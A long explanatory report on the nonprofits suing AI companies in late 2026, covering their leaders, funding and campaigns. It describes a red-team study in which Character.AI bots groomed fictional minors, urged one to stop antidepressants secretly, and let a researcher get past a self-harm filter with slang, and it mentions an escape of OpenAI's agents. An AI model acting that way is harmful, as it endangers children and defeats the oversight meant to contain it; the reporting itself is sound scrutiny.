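In September 2026 the group published an estimate that Apple had earned about $150 million over five years from customers in the United States, Britain and Australia who stored abuse images on iCloud. Heat Initiative's *Research* puts the number of those customers at 460,000 men. That is roughly $5 a month each, about what a person might pay for extra storage. The total is about $30 million a year, while Apple's yearly revenue is more than $400 billion. If the estimate is right, earning this money is shameful, but the amount is too small to explain why Apple does not scan for these images.

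The same report says that in 2025 Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok each sent NCMEC more than a million reports of child sexual abuse, while Apple sent fewer than 300. These numbers show how little Apple looks for abuse material, but not how much each service holds, because a company that does not look will find very little. The comparison also put Google and Meta among the better performers, two months before Heat sued both.

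Apple has not brought back the scanning. According to Gardner's profile at World Without Exploitation, Heat prompted Apple to expand its safety features. That may be true of later changes, but Neuenschwander's letter, written before the campaign went public, already listed several improvements, such as turning on nudity warnings by default for children's accounts.

The courts have not made Apple act either. Abuse victims sued the company in 2024, and it relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from most claims over what their users post or store. West Virginia's attorney general filed a separate suit in 2026. That July, a judge dismissed a proposed class action that accused Apple of failing to stop abuse material on iCloud (Mendes, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit accusing Apple of failing to stop CSAM on iCloud*). Heat nevertheless has a programme for what it calls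 impact litigation, lawsuits meant to change how an industry behaves.

### Who paid for it

Heat Initiative has a staff of two but uses expensive tactics such as planes and full-page advertisements. In 2023, it had $2 million from donors including the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, founded by the British billionaire hedge fund manager Chris Hohn, and the Oak Foundation, founded by another British billionaire. The Oak Foundation had earlier given $250,000 to a group that wanted to weaken protections for end-to-end encryption in European law.

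Heat's website listed no funders, staff or leaders at the time, but its terms of use stated that the site belonged to the Hopewell Fund. Liao confirmed that Hopewell was Heat's fiscal sponsor, so Hopewell's board was also Heat's board.

Hopewell belongs to a network of Democratic-leaning nonprofits that the consulting firm Arabella Advisors helped run. Critics call the network's funds "dark money" because the public often cannot see who donated the money. Robert Maguire of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, compared the network's structure to that of the Koch brothers' conservative network. Green said he was uncomfortable with "anonymous rich people with unknown agendas" pushing for such an invasion of privacy.

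Gardner declined to list the donors but said that none of the money came from governments or law enforcement. Liao explained the secrecy by saying that people who take on a company like Apple probably don't want their names out front. That fear is reasonable for an abuse survivor but less convincing for a billionaire's foundation. The wish for privacy also sounds odd from a group that wanted Apple to check everybody's photos.

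Still, the criticism has little bearing on whether Apple should scan. Fiscal sponsorship is legal and common among new projects, and Heat's $2 million was tiny compared with the roughly $1.2 billion that the wider network spent in 2020. The Intercept disclosed that one of its own major funders, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, had given large sums to Hopewell.

Heat's legal status has since changed. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs list the group as Heat Initiative, Inc., a separate corporation. It is unclear when Heat incorporated, or whether Hopewell still handles any of its money. Hopewell's Form 990 would include the group's income for at least 2023.

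### From stored photos to chatbots

Heat's work on AI began with the same kind of image. In *AI is Supercharging the Child Sex Abuse Crisis. Companies Need to Act*, Gardner (2024) warned that anyone could now make sexual pictures of a real child with the click of a button. She was already seeing reports of fake nude images of school pupils.

AI also makes Heat's original remedy less effective, because hash matching only detects known images and will miss a newly generated one until somebody finds and reports it. The most reliable way to stop such pictures is to stop the software from making them. That probably helps explain why the group moved from asking companies to search for abuse towards asking them to test products before release.

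Heat Initiative's main AI study examined conversations on Character.AI, a service where users create chatbots with the personalities of celebrities, fictional characters or invented people, and publish them for others to talk to. The service had more than 28 million monthly users and, in 2025, accepted anyone who gave their age as 13 or over. Families had already blamed it for serious harm. In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued the company over his suicide earlier that year.

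### Fifty hours on Character.AI

Heat partnered with ParentsTogether Action, a parents' advocacy group, on the group's 2025 report, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*. Adult researchers from ParentsTogether invented five children and opened an account for each: Olivia, 12; Emma, 13; Amir and River, both 14; and Connor, 15. Olivia's account gave her age as 13, the minimum, but she told every bot she was 12.

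The researchers chose ten bots for each child, all with at least 5,000 earlier interactions, and had a 15-minute conversation with each one. They stated the child's age within the first five minutes. Then they dropped any bot that gave dull or repetitive answers and kept those that asked questions and suggested ideas. That left 26 of the 50 bots for longer conversations of 30 to 60 minutes.

In about 50 hours they counted 669 harmful interactions, or one roughly every five minutes. Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped them to sort these into five groups:

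| Type of harm | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Adult characters started romantic or sexual role-play and told the child to hide it from parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Bots claimed to be real people, or to feel abandoned when the child was away |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | Bots suggested armed robbery or a fake kidnapping |
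| Mental health risks | 58 | A bot advised a 13-year-old to stop taking antidepressants |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Bots went along with racist or sexist remarks |

In one of the most alarming conversations, Emma mentioned her antidepressants to a bot based on Rey, a *Star Wars* character. The bot replied that she was too young for them, suggested that she stop and explained how to hide this from her parents. In another conversation, Character.AI's filter blocked Emma's reference to self-harm and offered her a helpline. The researcher then rephrased the reference in slang that a therapist or another teenager might have recognised, and the bot replied that it sounded nice.

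The researchers wanted Character.AI to limit its service to verified adults. The company replied that it could not comment on the test design because nobody had consulted it before publication. It confirmed that users had created the bots imitating the actor Timothée Chalamet and the singer Chappell Roan, and that it had removed both. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots. That was close to what the study recommended, but the company was also facing lawsuits from families and pressure from senators, so Heat can claim only part of the credit.

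The study is good evidence that these conversations could happen on accounts that Character.AI knew belonged to minors. ParentsTogether published the full transcripts, so anyone can check its judgement. But the figure of one harmful interaction every five minutes is a much less reliable guide to what children normally experience.

The short conversations took only about 12 and a half hours. The researchers spent the rest of the time with the 26 bots they had picked for being talkative, and sometimes raised sensitive subjects to see what would happen. Connor, for instance, brought up his father's guns and said he wanted to take one to school. The bot, which was imitating the football player Patrick Mahomes, replied that this "might be a bad look". That was a terrible answer, but the researcher had chosen to raise the subject. Real teenagers do bring up such things, but probably less often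 than adults looking for failures.

The total is also hard to interpret. Every harmful reply counted as one instance, so a single conversation could add dozens. The definition of harm was broad. Excessive praise could count as grooming, and asking for more time together could count as manipulation. Either one added as much to the total as advice to stop taking medicine.

Heat Initiative has since overstated the finding. Its home page reports the rate at which "kids experienced one harmful interaction" with the chatbots, but no children took part in the test.

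Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google, now a defendant in the November case, to start Character.AI. In 2024, Google hired them back and licensed Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. The study did not test Google's own chatbot or those of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

### Grok, Snapchat and the ballot measure

Heat began targeting Grok in 2026, after users of the social network X got it to make sexualised pictures of real women and some children around the New Year. At the June demonstration, Heat and its partners asked Apple to clear its App Store of Grok, X and all "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Heat was still pressing Apple, its old opponent, but five months later it sued SpaceX's AI business, which includes Grok's maker.

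The group also surveyed 1,016 Snapchat users aged 10 to 17. More than half reported seeing unsafe content or receiving unsafe messages in the past year, and one in three had in the past month. Heat's staff then opened accounts registered to 13-year-olds to see what Snapchat would show them, much as the researchers had done with Character.AI. The survey is more useful than the test accounts for judging how common the problem is because children answered it, although "unsafe" can cover anything from a rude message to contact from a predator.

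In March 2026 a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups wrote to OpenAI, asking it to completely withdraw the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI and the children's media group Common Sense Media were backing the proposed California law as a ballot measure.

According to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, the coalition thought the ballot measure's protections for children were too narrow and that it would make it harder for families to sue. The coalition also objected to a company writing the rules for harms that its own product had caused. Weak protections could have been difficult to strengthen later, because California's legislature generally cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it or voters agree.

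The letter noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. It also cited OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Much therefore depends on the chatbot's answers, though the figure doesn't measure how many people they harmed.

It is unclear whether Heat signed the letter. EPIC names no other members of the coalition in its announcement, and the description fits dozens of other groups as well as Heat. The letter is therefore better evidence of what child safety groups were demanding that spring than of anything Heat did.

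By November 2026, Heat's home page listed "AI safety organizations" among its allies, alongside survivors, parents and lawyers. The page opens with a demand that companies prove technology is safe for children before it reaches them. That demand helps explain why a child safety group would join a case about catastrophic risk, but it calls for testing before release. A company could meet it and keep building more capable models, which the proposed injunction would forbid.

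## What is the Alliance for Secure AI?

The Alliance for Secure AI is a nonprofit in Washington that warns the public and politicians about advanced AI. Unlike Public Citizen and Heat Initiative, it has worked on AI from the start. It launched in June 2025, less than eighteen months before it sued. Brendan Steinhauser, its founder and chief executive, is a Republican campaign strategist who became known through the Tea Party, the movement against taxes and government spending that rose to prominence in 2009.

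The group describes its mission as educating policymakers and the public about the implications of advanced AI, according to Brendan Steinhauser's author page at the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet. Education suits its tax status as a 501(c)(3) charity, but the group also campaigns for regulation. Charities can opt for a fixed limit on their lobbying, which starts at 20 per cent of the first $500,000 they spend in a year.

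### From the Tea Party to AI

Steinhauser comes from Flatonia, a small town in Texas. He became national director of federal and state campaigns at FreedomWorks, a free-market group that organised Tea Party activists, and travelled to more than 40 states for it. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Staff* page says he was the lead organiser of the Taxpayer March on Washington on 12 September 2009, and calls it the largest protest by limited-government activists in American history. Some activists claimed that more than a million people came, but the city's fire department estimated 60,000 to 70,000.

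In 2012 Steinhauser and his wife, Randan, started a public relations and political consulting firm in Texas. John Cornyn, one of the state's two Republican senators, hired him the next year to manage his 2014 re-election campaign. Steinhauser's experience as a Tea Party organiser was useful because Cornyn faced primary challengers from the right of his party. Steinhauser later worked on campaigns for Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul, Texas Republicans in the House of Representatives.

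It is less clear how he came to work on AI. His official biography goes straight from consulting to the Alliance and mentions only one other role in the field, a seat on the board of the AI Policy Institute, which is best known for its opinion polls. In *Shifting the Narrative*, a flattering profile of the Alliance in International Business Times, he complained that companies were selling AI as a miracle cure while very few people asked "what we might be giving up along the way". His complaint explains why he is worried, but not when or why he took up the issue.

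Steinhauser has said more about why other conservatives object to AI. Many evangelicals believe that God made people in his own image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing should supersede them. Steinhauser told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that this belief was the crux of what was happening on the right. He was describing a movement he wanted to reach, so it may not be his own reason.

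He isn't the only Tea Party organiser to move into AI safety campaigning. In April 2026, Amy Kremer, who calls herself the founder of the modern Tea Party, became chair of Humans First, another AI safety group. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the group was nonpartisan when it recruited her and wanted her help reaching conservatives.

### A staff of communicators

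In March 2026 the Alliance listed ten staff. Six worked in communications or creative jobs, two worked on policy, and none were AI researchers. The group's expertise is in persuading people, and it has to rely on others for technical claims about what the models can do.

The staff come from both parties. Anang Mittal, who runs the creative work, was head of digital for the Speaker of the House and earlier creative director for Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader. Peyton Hornberger, the communications director, came from Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth organisation, as did the social media manager. Stephanie Justice, the press secretary, worked for the Democratic National Committee in 2024, and Caleb Knapp, the senior policy manager, worked on Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

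Riki Parikh, the policy director, was an aide to two Democratic senators and then an adviser at the Department of Homeland Security. He has also worked in public affairs and policy communications at LinkedIn and at Meta, which the Alliance is now suing.

### One advertisement for each side

The Alliance introduced itself on 30 June 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign in the Washington area. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes the campaign's two advertisements.

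The ad for conservatives ran on Fox News and Newsmax. It used a clip from the podcast of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, in which Cruz asks Elon Musk for the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity. "Likely 20 percent," Musk replies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, then warns that what technology companies call productivity will mean eliminating their human workers.

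The other, for viewers of CNN and MSNBC, was about jobs. Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcaster, predicts that AI will disrupt the labour market more than anything before it, and Senator Bernie Sanders warns viewers that their present jobs will have disappeared 10 or 15 years from now.

The extinction warning went to conservatives but not liberals, which is a little surprising. The Alliance may have thought that Musk, who had been working for Trump until a month earlier, would persuade Fox viewers more than any scientist would. It also used Cruz, even though he was the Senate's main defender of the ban on state AI laws that the Alliance opposed. The nonprofits' complaint likewise quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of their own products, and Musk appears in both.

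Musk gave no basis in the clip for the number the Alliance borrowed, so a viewer could reasonably wonder whether he was guessing. Roger McNamee, an investor who has become a critic of the technology industry, told Woolf that companies started talking about the probability of doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars and had to make their product look revolutionary. He also thought that software that applies statistics to stored data could threaten human existence only by putting so many people out of work that they revolted. If he is right about the companies' motives, the Alliance was giving them free publicity. But the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is hard to explain as marketing, and it was the kind of failure the Alliance had been warning about.

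### The fight over state laws

The Alliance's first big issue was federal preemption, particularly the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Public Citizen was also fighting. House Republicans had put the ban into Trump's budget bill in the spring of 2025. Democrats could not filibuster the bill in the Senate, so the ban needed only a simple majority. Most of the opposition began after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban.

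Democrats and trade unions were likely to object to the ban, but many conservatives did too. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI and that the ban would undo it. The Texas legislature meets every two years, so it could not have responded for some time. Seventeen Republican governors complained that Congress was taking away their power to protect their citizens. Bannon didn't want technology companies to have a decade without rules.

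Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It would have shortened the ban to five years and added some exemptions, but it failed after Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office to complain. She instead co-sponsored the amendment to remove the ban altogether, and the amendment passed almost unanimously.

The Alliance probably had little to do with that result. Its advertisements began on 30 June, and the Senate voted early the next morning. Its staff may have been talking to senators before the public launch, but much larger and older groups had been working on the vote for weeks. The vote was still encouraging for Steinhauser, because he was trying to build a coalition from Sanders to Bannon.

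But few of the conservatives in that coalition wanted AI development to stop. Paxton said she wanted Texas to remain "a light touch regulation state". Even a group of Christian ministers who had written to the White House in May calling for caution wanted to see "the AI revolution accelerating responsibly". The coalition could oppose preemption because its members only had to agree on who may write the rules, not on what the rules should be.

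When Trump revived the idea in a December 2025 executive order, the Alliance opposed that as well. In June 2026, House members published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws. The Alliance called instead for minimum federal standards, which Public Citizen's J.B. Branch had asked Congress for six months earlier. It also praised AI safety measures that Florida Republicans were proposing, and in August Parikh was still arguing for stronger state rules.

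The November lawsuit also relies on a state law, California's Unfair Competition Law, but the 2025 ban would probably have left that law in place. The ban made an exception for general laws that treat AI like other products, and the Unfair Competition Law applies to every kind of business.

### Children, surveillance and lost jobs

Hornberger sorted the public's worries about AI into "two big buckets", one for acute harms and the other for existential threats and long-term risks. Much of the Alliance's work in its first year addressed acute harms. In a July 2025 opinion piece about surveillance for USA Today, she criticised the use of AI by Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government. The Alliance also accused Meta and OpenAI of failing to prevent harm to children. Hornberger drew attention to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025.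 His parents sued OpenAI that August, saying ChatGPT had encouraged him.

In March 2026 the group started JobLoss.ai, a website that counts jobs lost to AI. According to an early version of the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*, the site includes any job cut in which someone cited AI as a contributing factor, and by April it had counted more than 127,000. The total given for June was more than 125,000, though a running total should not fall. The Alliance may have removed some cases, or someone may have rounded or dated one of the figures carelessly.

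The count is also a rough measure of AI's effect on employment. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI for layoffs, since that makes it look modern. The site probably also misses some losses, because it cannot count jobs that employers quietly decided not to fill. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The website is useful as a list of what companies have said in public, and it gives the Alliance something new to show reporters, but 125,000 is not an estimate of AI's total effect on jobs.

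### A budget that does not add up

Little is known about the Alliance's finances. Granted's *Future Tech Insights Inc*, a nonprofit directory entry, lists the group under its legal name, with an address in San Francisco. The entry dates the group's charitable status to 2025 and gives its annual revenue and assets as $100,000 each, with no year for either figure.

Those figures seem to come from a return that predates the Alliance's work. They cannot describe the group since its launch, because a six-figure advertising campaign costs at least $100,000. The first two advertisements alone would have used up all the money, and ten salaries would cost several times more. Revenue and assets are also equal, so the group had spent almost none of what it received. The San Francisco address is surprising for a Washington group, but it may just belong to whoever handled the paperwork.

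The group's Form 990 for 2025 should give a much better idea of its budget, but probably won't show who its donors are, which remains unclear. If the Alliance's fiscal year is the calendar year, the return was due by mid-November 2026 at the latest, within days of the lawsuit, and the IRS usually takes some months to publish returns.

Some of the main donors to work on AI risk do publish their grants. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, gives away millions of dollars a year on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2026 the fund also advised Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its recommendations for 2024 to 2026 include neither the Alliance nor Future Tech Insights, but they do include two organisations with ties to it:

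| Organisation | Connection | Grants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Steinhauser is on its board | About $2.1 million, 2024 and 2025 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Its lawyer Tyler Whitmer represents the four plaintiffs | At least $1.2 million, 2024 to 2026 |

This does not show that either man has given the Alliance anything. The money for Whitmer's organisation was for general support, so it isn't evidence that they chose to back this lawsuit. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and a freeze would stop the company from releasing better models just as it was selling shares to the public. That makes it harder to claim that they are using the courts to protect their investments.

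### Are these groups fronts for a few rich donors?

Critics say that groups like the Alliance look independent of each other but depend on the same few billionaires. OpenAI pursued a version of this theory in 2025, while fighting Musk in court over its restructuring. It subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, asking about their funders and any connection with him. Steinhauser replied that October that OpenAI seemed to think its critics were part of a conspiracy led by Musk, which he said was wrong because much of the AI safety community was also very critical of Musk's own AI company. The Alliance sued that company a year later along with the other four defendants, which supports his point about Musk, but his reply doesn't say who funds the Alliance.

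The broader charge is partly true. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists cover more than a hundred organisations, many of which cite and recruit from one another. They include conservative ones, such as the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and the Institute for Family Studies. They also include the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose publication Transformer interviewed Steinhauser and Hornberger. The money also pays for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, California, where people who normally made videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on how to warn their followers that AI could wipe out humanity.

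Donors have their own reasons for wanting a variety of groups. Coefficient Giving, the Moskovitz-funded grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, says that a policy group's influence depends partly on where its money comes from, and that right-of-centre groups do better with donors who are identifiably right of centre. It often advises other donors on their own giving instead of pooling the money. The advice only works if the public can identify the donors, though a critic could read it as a way to disguise where the money comes from. If the Alliance has conservative donors, it would probably benefit from naming them.

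Steinhauser had faced this kind of accusation before. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, called the Tea Party "AstroTurf", meaning a fake grassroots movement funded by rich people. FreedomWorks did have rich donors, but the marchers were real, and the next year their movement helped Republicans win the House. Something similar could be true of AI. Polls show that most Americans are worried about it, and their worry did not depend on Tallinn's money. But a few donors can decide which of those worries get an organisation, a staff and airtime.

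The AI industry has committed far more money. In August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Hornberger called this "a staggering amount of money for this kind of issue". One of the super PACs, Leading the Future, soon had an offshoot called Build American AI. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), the offshoot was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal instead of state regulation.

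The Alliance isn't a big spender, even among groups that favor AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on a single campaign for AI regulation, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Spending less than its allies doesn't excuse secrecy, but it does make the Alliance an unlikely mastermind.

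### Had it called for a halt?

The Alliance does not appear to have called for a halt to frontier AI before 12 November 2026. In 2025 it presented itself as moderate. International Business Times wrote that it was "not calling for a halt to AI innovation" and wanted companies to do more work on alignment (getting AI systems to follow human intentions) and interpretability (understanding how those systems work internally). Steinhauser said in the same profile that innovation and security "must go hand in hand". Politico described the group that September as pushing a middle-ground approach. The Alliance also supports export controls on advanced AI chips to China, a policy backed by many people who want America to build more powerful AI first.

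The Alliance for Secure AI's demands in 2026 were similar. Its *Our Priorities* page, from early that year, called for baseline standards for testing advanced models before and after release. Both that proposal and the federal floor the group wanted in June assumed that companies would keep releasing models.

Steinhauser could fairly say that he has not contradicted himself. The proposed injunction would not affect the thousands of companies that build on today's models, so it would not halt all AI innovation. The July escape and the incidents that followed also gave him good reason to change his mind. Already in 2025, he told International Business Times that anyone building something more intelligent than people had "better be sure" of keeping it aligned with human values, and added that "we don't know that we can". A person who believes both has a strong reason not to build it yet. Irreplaceable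 Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs, including the Alliance, make a similar argument: the companies have no reliable method of controlling their systems and must be stopped.

His position on China is harder to reconcile with the lawsuit. In September 2026 he was calling for a US-China agreement on governing AI, which could limit developers in both countries. The injunction would bind only the five American companies.

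## What is the Irreplaceable Education Fund?

The Irreplaceable Education Fund is the newest and least publicly documented of the four plaintiffs. It appears to be the charitable arm of Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that wants federal limits on AI. The advocacy group had a website by late August 2026, less than three months before the lawsuit. It is run by Phil Aroneanu, who spent two decades in climate and democracy campaigns.

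The Fund comes first in the caption, so lawyers will probably know the case by the Fund's name. Being first gives a plaintiff no extra rights. The plaintiffs aren't listed alphabetically, which may mean that the Fund led the lawsuit, but the lawyers could have had another reason.

### One name, probably two organisations

Strong circumstantial evidence suggests that the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the advocacy group Irreplaceable belong together. The Fund and its co-plaintiffs shorten its name to "Irreplaceable", the name the advocacy group uses. American advocacy groups also often set up a 501(c)(3) charity alongside them and call it an education fund, as the League of Conservation Voters did.

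Irreplaceable could not carry out its plans through a charity alone. It wants politicians who hope for the movement's support to endorse its demands in 2028, and a charity may not support candidates. People who sign up on its home page agree to receive "voter contact, donation asks, and informational messages". The advocacy group is therefore probably a 501(c)(4), although its home page doesn't list its legal form.

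If the Fund is a charity, it is a sensible choice of plaintiff, because tax law does not count lawsuits as lobbying and suing would not use up its lobbying allowance. The drawback is that the Fund is so new that it has little earlier work from which it could have diverted resources.

It is unclear when or where either organisation incorporated, or who sits on their boards. Aroneanu probably leads the Fund too, since paired organisations like these usually share staff.

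### From 350.org to AI

Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026), a notice for a talk in New York on 23 September, introduces Aroneanu as the executive director of "a new advocacy organization fighting for AI regulations". It does not call him the founder, so someone else may have started the group.

Aroneanu studied at Middlebury College in Vermont, where the climate writer Bill McKibben taught. In 2007 he helped start Step It Up, a national climate campaign, according to his biography at Roosevelt House, a public policy institute in New York. He, McKibben and several other Middlebury graduates later founded 350.org, which they named after their target for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Aroneanu explained to O'Neil (2009), in *Setting the Bar at 350*, that 350 parts per million is the safe level. In October 2009, supporters held more than 5,200 events in 181 countries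 to publicise the number.

He then worked on the campaign against Keystone XL, a pipeline to carry oil from Canada's tar sands, and on another pressing universities and other investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. According to Climate United's *Phil Aroneanu*, he also ran Bernie Sanders' 2016 presidential campaign in New York. The Org's *Phil Aroneanu* lists later jobs in digital organising at the American Civil Liberties Union, in strategy at the Jewish climate group Dayenu, and in the Energy Department's solar office, where he worked until September 2024. After that he joined Climate United, a nonprofit that finances clean energy and sued in 2025 over a frozen federal grant of nearly $7 billion.

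None of these jobs was mainly about AI, but by 2026 many climate campaigners were turning their attention to it. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) reported that, with climate action stalled, the movement was finding new momentum in local fights against data centres. In January, *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (Low, 2026) had accused large AI firms of lobbying for permissive rules while disguising their energy use and climate impact.

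Some of these campaigners also worry about extinction. In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) raises concerns about pollution, electricity and jobs, then mentions the serious people who think AI might kill most or all of us. He considers these "pretty good reasons to pull the plug on this technology", though he still thinks the greenhouse effect is by far the biggest threat.

The notice for Aroneanu's talk goes further and claims that "the environmental story and the labor story of AI are the same", because a few billionaires are behind both. But the two problems can occur separately, since a data centre that runs entirely on solar power could still put people out of work.

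### A say, a stake and a slowdown

Irreplaceable has three demands. "A say" means ordinary Americans, not the companies, should decide how and where AI gets used. "A stake" means an economy that works for everybody, not just "Big AI". "A slowdown" means preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks to people and the planet.

The group describes a future in which AI expands people's creativity and speeds up science, and it doesn't oppose AI as such. It is much harsher about the executives, who it says "openly admit they're building a doomsday machine" and admit that they don't care as long as the money keeps coming. Several executives have said something close to the first claim, but the second is unfair, since most of the warnings the plaintiffs quote came with calls for caution.

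"Slowdown" also understates the third demand, which would ban a whole class of systems. The size of that class depends on the wording. On its careers page, Irreplaceable says it wants to prevent "the development of superintelligence that poses existential risks", which might allow a superintelligence shown to be safe. The injunction is much broader and would rule out even a model slightly better at bookkeeping.

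The lawsuit would do little for the other two demands. Employers could go on replacing workers with today's models, and the data centres that run them would still need electricity. The suit also fits poorly with "a say", because it asks one judge in San Francisco to settle a question that Irreplaceable thinks the public should decide. The group could answer that the judge would be applying a law that elected legislators passed, though those legislators were not thinking about superintelligence.

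### The wait for a new president

In Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, the group sets itself one main task a year:

| Year | Stage | What the group intends to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Build the base | Turn anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children into political power |
| 2027 | Convene the coalition | Agree on a federal agenda with labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations |
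| 2028 | Make AI an election issue | Press every politician to endorse a say, a stake and a slowdown |
| 2029 | Turn support into policy | Push a new president and Congress to pass legislation in their first hundred days |
| 2030 | Have the rules in place | See binding regulations on the books by 1 January |

The plan assumes that little will pass while Trump is president. That is realistic, because he can veto what the new Democratic Congress passes, but it means accepting three more years without binding federal rules. Even if Congress then acted within a hundred days, federal agencies would have only about eight months to write the detailed regulations. They often need longer, so Congress would have to put most of the limits in the law itself.

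Members of Congress who side with the industry can expect "hundreds of angry people at every town hall". Tea Party activists did much the same to Democrats over health care in the summer of 2009. Brendan Steinhauser, now of the Alliance for Secure AI, was one of the movement's organisers at the time.

### Where a lawsuit fits

Irreplaceable's plan does not mention lawsuits. The best explanation for suing anyway is that the plan would take too long. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs argue that the companies are rapidly approaching the point at which AI improves itself without human help, and they cite Google DeepMind's view that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. The plan would deliver its rules at the start of that year, which is dangerously slow if the complaint is right. A court is one of the few institutions that could order a halt before 2029 without Trump's agreement.

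However, a contested case on this scale can easily take two years to reach trial, and the losing side would appeal. Unless a judge granted a preliminary order, the case could still be going when the new president took office.

Irreplaceable's organising may benefit from the suit more than it helps the case. The suit put an almost unknown group in the national news alongside a 55-year-old one. It also brought Irreplaceable together with a consumer group and a child safety group, two of the four kinds of partner it planned to recruit in 2027. The other two, labour and climate organisations, are not part of the case.

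Keystone XL is an encouraging precedent for combining protests with lawsuits. Police arrested more than a thousand protesters at sit-ins outside the White House in 2011, and the protests helped to persuade President Obama to reject the pipeline in 2015. President Trump revived it, but in 2018 a federal judge blocked construction because the government's environmental review was inadequate. The delay kept the pipeline unbuilt until President Biden took office and canceled its permit in 2021.

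But the pipeline's opponents had a specific federal law that required the government to study the environmental effects before approving the project. No such law requires a review before a company trains a new model. The plaintiffs have only a general statute on business practices, and California judges can decline to hear claims under it that would draw them into complicated economic policy. Losing on that ground would hurt Irreplaceable less than losing on the facts, because it could quote the judge when telling Congress that only legislators can fix the problem.

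### Do the borrowed methods work?

People who work on AI safety have mostly tried to persuade companies and officials in private. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a disagreement over whether to seek broad public support instead, as the climate movement did. One worry is that organizers of a mass movement can't choose everyone who joins. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist from the group Stop AI, though the group condemned violence.

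Pull the Plug, a group in Britain, is making a similar effort to Irreplaceable's. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, helped set it up. The group first appeared at the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*.

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who shared the stage with Aroneanu in September, prefers an older model. Two days after their talk, *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recommended the early-1980s campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race. The defence analyst Randall Forsberg had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought people would support a simple demand that applied to both sides, and they did. In 1980, 59 per cent of voters backed the idea in three Massachusetts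 districts that also voted for Ronald Reagan. In 1982, about a million people marched for it in New York.

The injunction is simple, like Forsberg's freeze, and perhaps resembles it more than "a say, a stake and a slowdown" does. It sets a fixed limit, much as 350.org did for carbon dioxide, though carbon dioxide is far easier to measure than a model's capability. Unlike her freeze, the injunction isn't mutual, because it would bind no Chinese developer, and Irreplaceable's plan has no international stage either.

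Politics may be a bigger difficulty. Lovely credits the freeze campaign with deliberately courting Republicans, retired admirals and Catholic bishops. Climate campaigners never managed that on the same scale, and climate became one of the most partisan issues in America. Irreplaceable's director worked for Sanders, and the group raises money through ActBlue, the donation platform Democrats use. Worry about AI is still fairly bipartisan, but a campaign that looks like the climate movement could change that. The Alliance for Secure AI, which has a Republican founder, is useful protection against this.

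Both movements had sobering results. The nuclear freeze never became policy, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984, although in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The climate movement's equivalent of 2029 was 2009, when a new Democratic president took office with large majorities in Congress. The House passed a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen from about 387 parts per million in 2009 to more than 420 now.

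The methods may still have helped, since emissions might have grown faster without the protests. But the movement did better at stopping particular projects than at limiting a whole industry, which is what Irreplaceable wants to do. Irreplaceable does have the advantage of fewer companies to take on. Climate campaigners faced thousands of oil, gas and coal companies, while only a handful of American companies build frontier AI.

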